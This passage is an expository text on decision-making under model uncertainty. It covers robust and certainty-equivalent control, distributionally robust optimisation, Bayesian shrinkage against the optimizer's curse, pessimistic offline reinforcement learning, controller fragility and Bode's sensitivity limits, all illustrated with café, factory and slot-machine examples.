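All three cautious designs stabilise the real system at close to the best achievable cost. If the estimate was right, however, their cost is above the optimum, by 26 per cent for averaging and up to 73 per cent for the design that minimises the worst-case cost. The increase is largest for that last design because it is tuned entirely to a = 1.06, the hardest system in the range. Its cost is only slightly lower than the others' at a = 1.05, but at a = 1.06 it is about 132, against 158 and 178 for the other two cautious designs. It also remains stable at a = 1.10, where the other designs are unstable, so it gives some protection if the range was too narrow.

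Fujinami and colleagues also improve the earlier guarantee for robust control from 1/√N to 1/N, the same rate as for certainty equivalence but with a larger constant. Domain randomisation achieves both the 1/N rate and the best possible dependence on H and FI if the engineer draws the random models from a suitable region around the estimate.

In an experiment repeated 500 times on a system with three state variables, the two cautious methods, robust control and domain randomisation, stabilised the system with less data than certainty equivalence needed. As data accumulated, domain randomisation overtook robust control. The theory does not yet explain domain randomisation's early advantage over certainty equivalence, because the proof for domain randomisation requires even more data than the proof for certainty equivalence.

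Averaging also depends on the tails of the distribution. If a policy fails to stabilise even one group of models with positive probability, its average long-run cost is infinite. For the café, a normal distribution for α would rule out every policy except β = 0, because it gives some probability to arbitrarily strong actuators. Real training runs are finite, so the measured cost stays finite, but they can hide slow instability. As we saw, the shift register with a 1 per cent error looked stable for 100 steps.

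The effect on the margins also depends on what the engineer randomises. When Venkataraman and Seiler varied the actuator's strength during training, both the margins and the cost increased. Adding more process noise instead would have made the margins smaller, as Doyle had noted.

### Making the forecast honest

The methods so far aim to choose a better policy, but others address the forecast first. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies the worst-case idea to the probability distribution that generated the data. It suits one-off decisions, such as how much stock to order, where the model is a record of past demand.

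For a decision fixed in advance, the average cost over past data underestimates the expected cost about half the time, however much data we have. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead forecasts the highest expected cost under any distribution within relative entropy r of the data. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that the chance of the true expected cost exceeding this forecast falls roughly like e^(−rT) with T observations, and that any less cautious forecast fails to achieve this rate for at least one distribution.

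If the true distribution is within distance r, the forecast is high enough for every decision, so the guarantee still holds for the one that looks best. Unbiased estimates lack this protection, because picking the decision that looks best tends to pick one whose estimate is too optimistic, which is the optimizer's curse.

For small r, the required safety margin is about √(2r) standard deviations of the cost. Suppose there are 1,000 observations, the uncertain quantity has 10 possible values, and we want at most a 5 per cent chance of disappointment. The paper's bound for finite samples then gives a margin of about 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 from the usual normal approximation for a single decision fixed in advance.

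A decision can be poor even when the forecast does not understate its cost. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that a bound on disappointment can hold for a decision with a large excess cost, because the bound requires no knowledge of the optimal decision. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (2021) extends the approach to data in which each observation depends on the previous one, and treats low actual cost and low disappointment as competing goals.

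Bayesian shrinkage is the remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed for the optimizer's curse. Suppose that, before seeing any estimates, we expect projects to have an average value of m with variance τ². If an estimate V has error variance s², and everything is normally distributed, the corrected value is

m + (V − m) × τ²/(τ² + s²)

The earlier company compared raw estimates whose errors had a standard deviation of 1. In 97.5 per cent of cases, it chose one of ten worthless speculative projects over a project known to be worth 0.5. With m = 0 and τ = 0.5, the correction divides each speculative estimate by five, so a speculative project needs a raw estimate above 2.5 to be chosen. This reduces the mistake to 6 per cent of cases.

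If the prior is right, each project's corrected value equals its expected true value given all the estimates, so choosing the project with the highest corrected value introduces no further bias. But the result is sensitive to the prior. With τ = 1, the company still chooses a speculative project 82 per cent of the time.

A hierarchical model reduces this dependence by estimating τ from the projects themselves. Here, errors alone would typically explain all the variation among the ten estimates, so the estimate of τ would be close to zero. The blog post *The Optimizer's Curse* mentions another article, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, that used the same kind of model.

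When every project has the same prior and equally noisy estimates, shrinkage multiplies all the differences between estimates by the same factor, so it corrects the forecast but leaves the choice unchanged. Bastani and colleagues similarly object that statistical corrections for the winner's curse cannot turn an ineffective policy into a good one. They instead account for the later evaluation when choosing the policy, trading expected improvement against the strength of the evidence that a test could provide. This favours policies closer to current practice.

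### Avoiding what the data do not cover

Optimism is useful when a reinforcement learning system can still experiment, because trying an action that might be good reveals whether it is. With a fixed dataset, the system can't correct its estimates this way. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that optimism then leads to policies that confidently choose actions with little support in the data. Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty from each estimated value, with larger penalties where data are scarce.

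The factory owner can apply this to the 100 hours at high speed without a breakdown. That record is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a breakdown probability of up to 3 per cent per hour. At 3 per cent and γ = 0.99, high speed is worth about 25 and normal speed 90. The pessimistic owner therefore runs the machine at normal speed, which is the right choice when the true probability is 1 per cent.

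If high speed is actually safe, the same caution loses 10. The pessimistic estimate would favour high speed only after about 2,670 hours at that speed without a breakdown, and an owner who always runs the machine at normal speed never collects those hours.

Pessimism also works with less complete data. Certainty equivalence needs good data on every policy it might choose, because overestimating even one can lead to a bad choice. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a pessimistic method can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly.

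Neural networks offer no simple confidence limit like the owner's 3 per cent, so researchers train several networks on the same data and treat disagreement between their predictions as a sign of uncertainty. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) trains ten models and relies on a pessimistic subset of five. During training, the predicted return followed the true return closely but stayed below it, so the policy did better than predicted. More pessimistic subsets did not generally improve the policy, and the best setting varied between datasets. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) produces a range of policies with different levels of caution instead of committing to one setting.

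Comparing the predictions of an ensemble's members may not reveal an error they all share. Straight lines fitted to large samples of the earlier tent-shaped data would give nearly the same predictions, even at the recommended dose, where the prediction was almost completely wrong.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question whether penalties for uncertainty are necessary. Their example is a choice between two slot machines over 100 rounds. The first pays 1 unit half the time, and the second never appears in the data. A policy with a large enough uncertainty penalty always plays the first. A Bayesian policy maximises average performance over the plausible models, so it tries the second and then settles on whichever looks better. Compared with always playing the first, ten trials of the second cost 3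 units in total if it pays 20 per cent of the time, but can lead to a gain of almost 30 if it pays 80 per cent of the time.

Their full method performed about as well as leading conservative methods over 33 datasets and set new records on 7. It did best on low-quality data, where imitating past behaviour is least useful. It works partly because it simulates far ahead, often for 64 to 512 steps. Short simulations rely heavily on a final estimate of all later rewards, which tends to be too high. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has 95 per cent of its full weight after 5 steps but only 8 per cent after 256. The method is still partly conservative, because it uses disagreement between models to decide when to stop a simulation.

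The slot machine example also assumes that a bad trial does little harm. The factory owner could wreck the machine in the first hour, and it would then be useless to learn that high speed was dangerous.

### Can a robust controller be fragile?

Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal*, raised a different objection. They took controllers from various optimal and robust methods and changed the controllers' coefficients instead of the model. In their examples, vanishingly small changes destabilised the loop. This would be a serious problem in practice, because computers round numbers and electronic components vary.

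Moreira and Basilio, in *Fragility problem revisited*, found that the measure behind this claim greatly exaggerated the problem. By that measure, a controller for a magnetic suspension tolerated changes of only about 10⁻¹³ per cent in its coefficients, which range from about a thousand to almost 10¹⁸. The critical change was mainly a reduction of 1,179 in a coefficient of 1,468, which is 80 per cent of that coefficient but a negligible fraction of the combined size of all of them. When Moreira and Basilio let every coefficient vary by the same percentage, the loop tolerated 6.58 per cent.

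Keel and Bhattacharyya's first example remained fragile even by the new measure, with a tolerance of 0.0377 per cent. Its designers had maximised only the upper gain margin and reached 3.5, while no linear controller for this system can reach 4. Moreira and Basilio blame such criteria and the choice of weights, rather than H-infinity methods themselves. Makila had already argued in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (1998) that the examples were badly chosen and that different criteria would fix the problem. The thesis *The robustness of H-infinity control* reports a digital H-infinity controller that kept working after large changes to its coefficients.

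The objection is still a useful warning about optimising for robustness. Maximising a design's tolerance for one error can make it lose its tolerance for errors that the criterion leaves out.

### Systems that resist every controller

So far, the engineer could always gain robustness by giving up some performance. Some systems limit how much robustness the engineer can achieve this way. Bode's integral expresses this limit through the sensitivity S, the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at each frequency. The loop gain L is a distance 1/|S| from the critical point −1, so when |S| is large, a small model error can also destabilise the loop.

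For a discrete-time linear system in which actions take effect one step later,

average of ln|S| over all frequencies = sum of ln|λ| over the unstable eigenvalues λ of the uncontrolled system

Reducing sensitivity at some frequencies therefore raises it at others. For x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), the average of ln |S| is ln 2, so |S| must be at least 2 at some frequency, whatever the controller. The policy u = −1.5x gives |S| = 2 at every frequency, while under u = −2x, |S| varies between 1 and 3.

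The shift register has no unstable eigenvalue, so its average is 0, and doing nothing gives |S| = 1 at every frequency. Its fragility came from the cost function, which the café can change, but no choice of cost function can remove the limit for the system that doubles.

Gunter Stein made this point in *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture published in 2003. He said sensitivity is like dirt that a control designer can shovel from one place to another but never get rid of. One of his examples was the X-29, an experimental forward-swept-wing aircraft that could not fly without active control. Its unstable motion grew at a rate of about 6 per second, and its hardware allowed effective feedback only up to about 40 radians per second.

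In continuous time, the area under ln|S| must equal π times the growth rate, or about 19 here. Spreading this area evenly over the available 40 radians per second gives |S| = 1.6 and a phase margin of about 36 degrees, which is less than the specified 45.

A related limit applies to the small-gain test. If the state of a one-variable system grows by a factor a at each step without control, then |T| is at least a at some frequency for every stabilising linear controller. So if actuator errors can exceed a fraction 1/a, no such controller can guarantee stability against all of them. The policy u = −ax/b, which an earlier section used to illustrate fragility, already achieves this limit.

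The remaining option is to change the system. Bitmead (2025), in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, quotes the control theorist Karl Åström: "The cardinal sin in control is to believe that the plant is given". (Control engineers call the system they control the plant.)

A faster actuator and sensor can greatly raise the limit on the guaranteed tolerance. If a state doubles every second and the controller acts once a second, then a = 2 and the limit is 50 per cent. If the controller acts ten times a second, the state grows by only 7 per cent between actions, and the limit rises to 93 per cent.

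Moving a sensor can also help, because its position determines the zeros of the transfer function. Keel and Bhattacharyya's first example has an unstable eigenvalue at 2 and a zero at 1. In continuous time, the peak of |T| must then be at least (2 + 1)/(2 − 1) = 3, which limits the guaranteed tolerance to 33 per cent. If a different sensor position moved the zero to 10, the minimum peak would fall to 12/8 = 1.5 and the limit would rise to 67 per cent.

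Sometimes the task is the easiest thing to change. If the café can accept deliveries close to its usual amount, instead of requiring each one to match the day before, its best policy is to place the usual order every day. It then no longer matters how strongly the baker reacts to changes.
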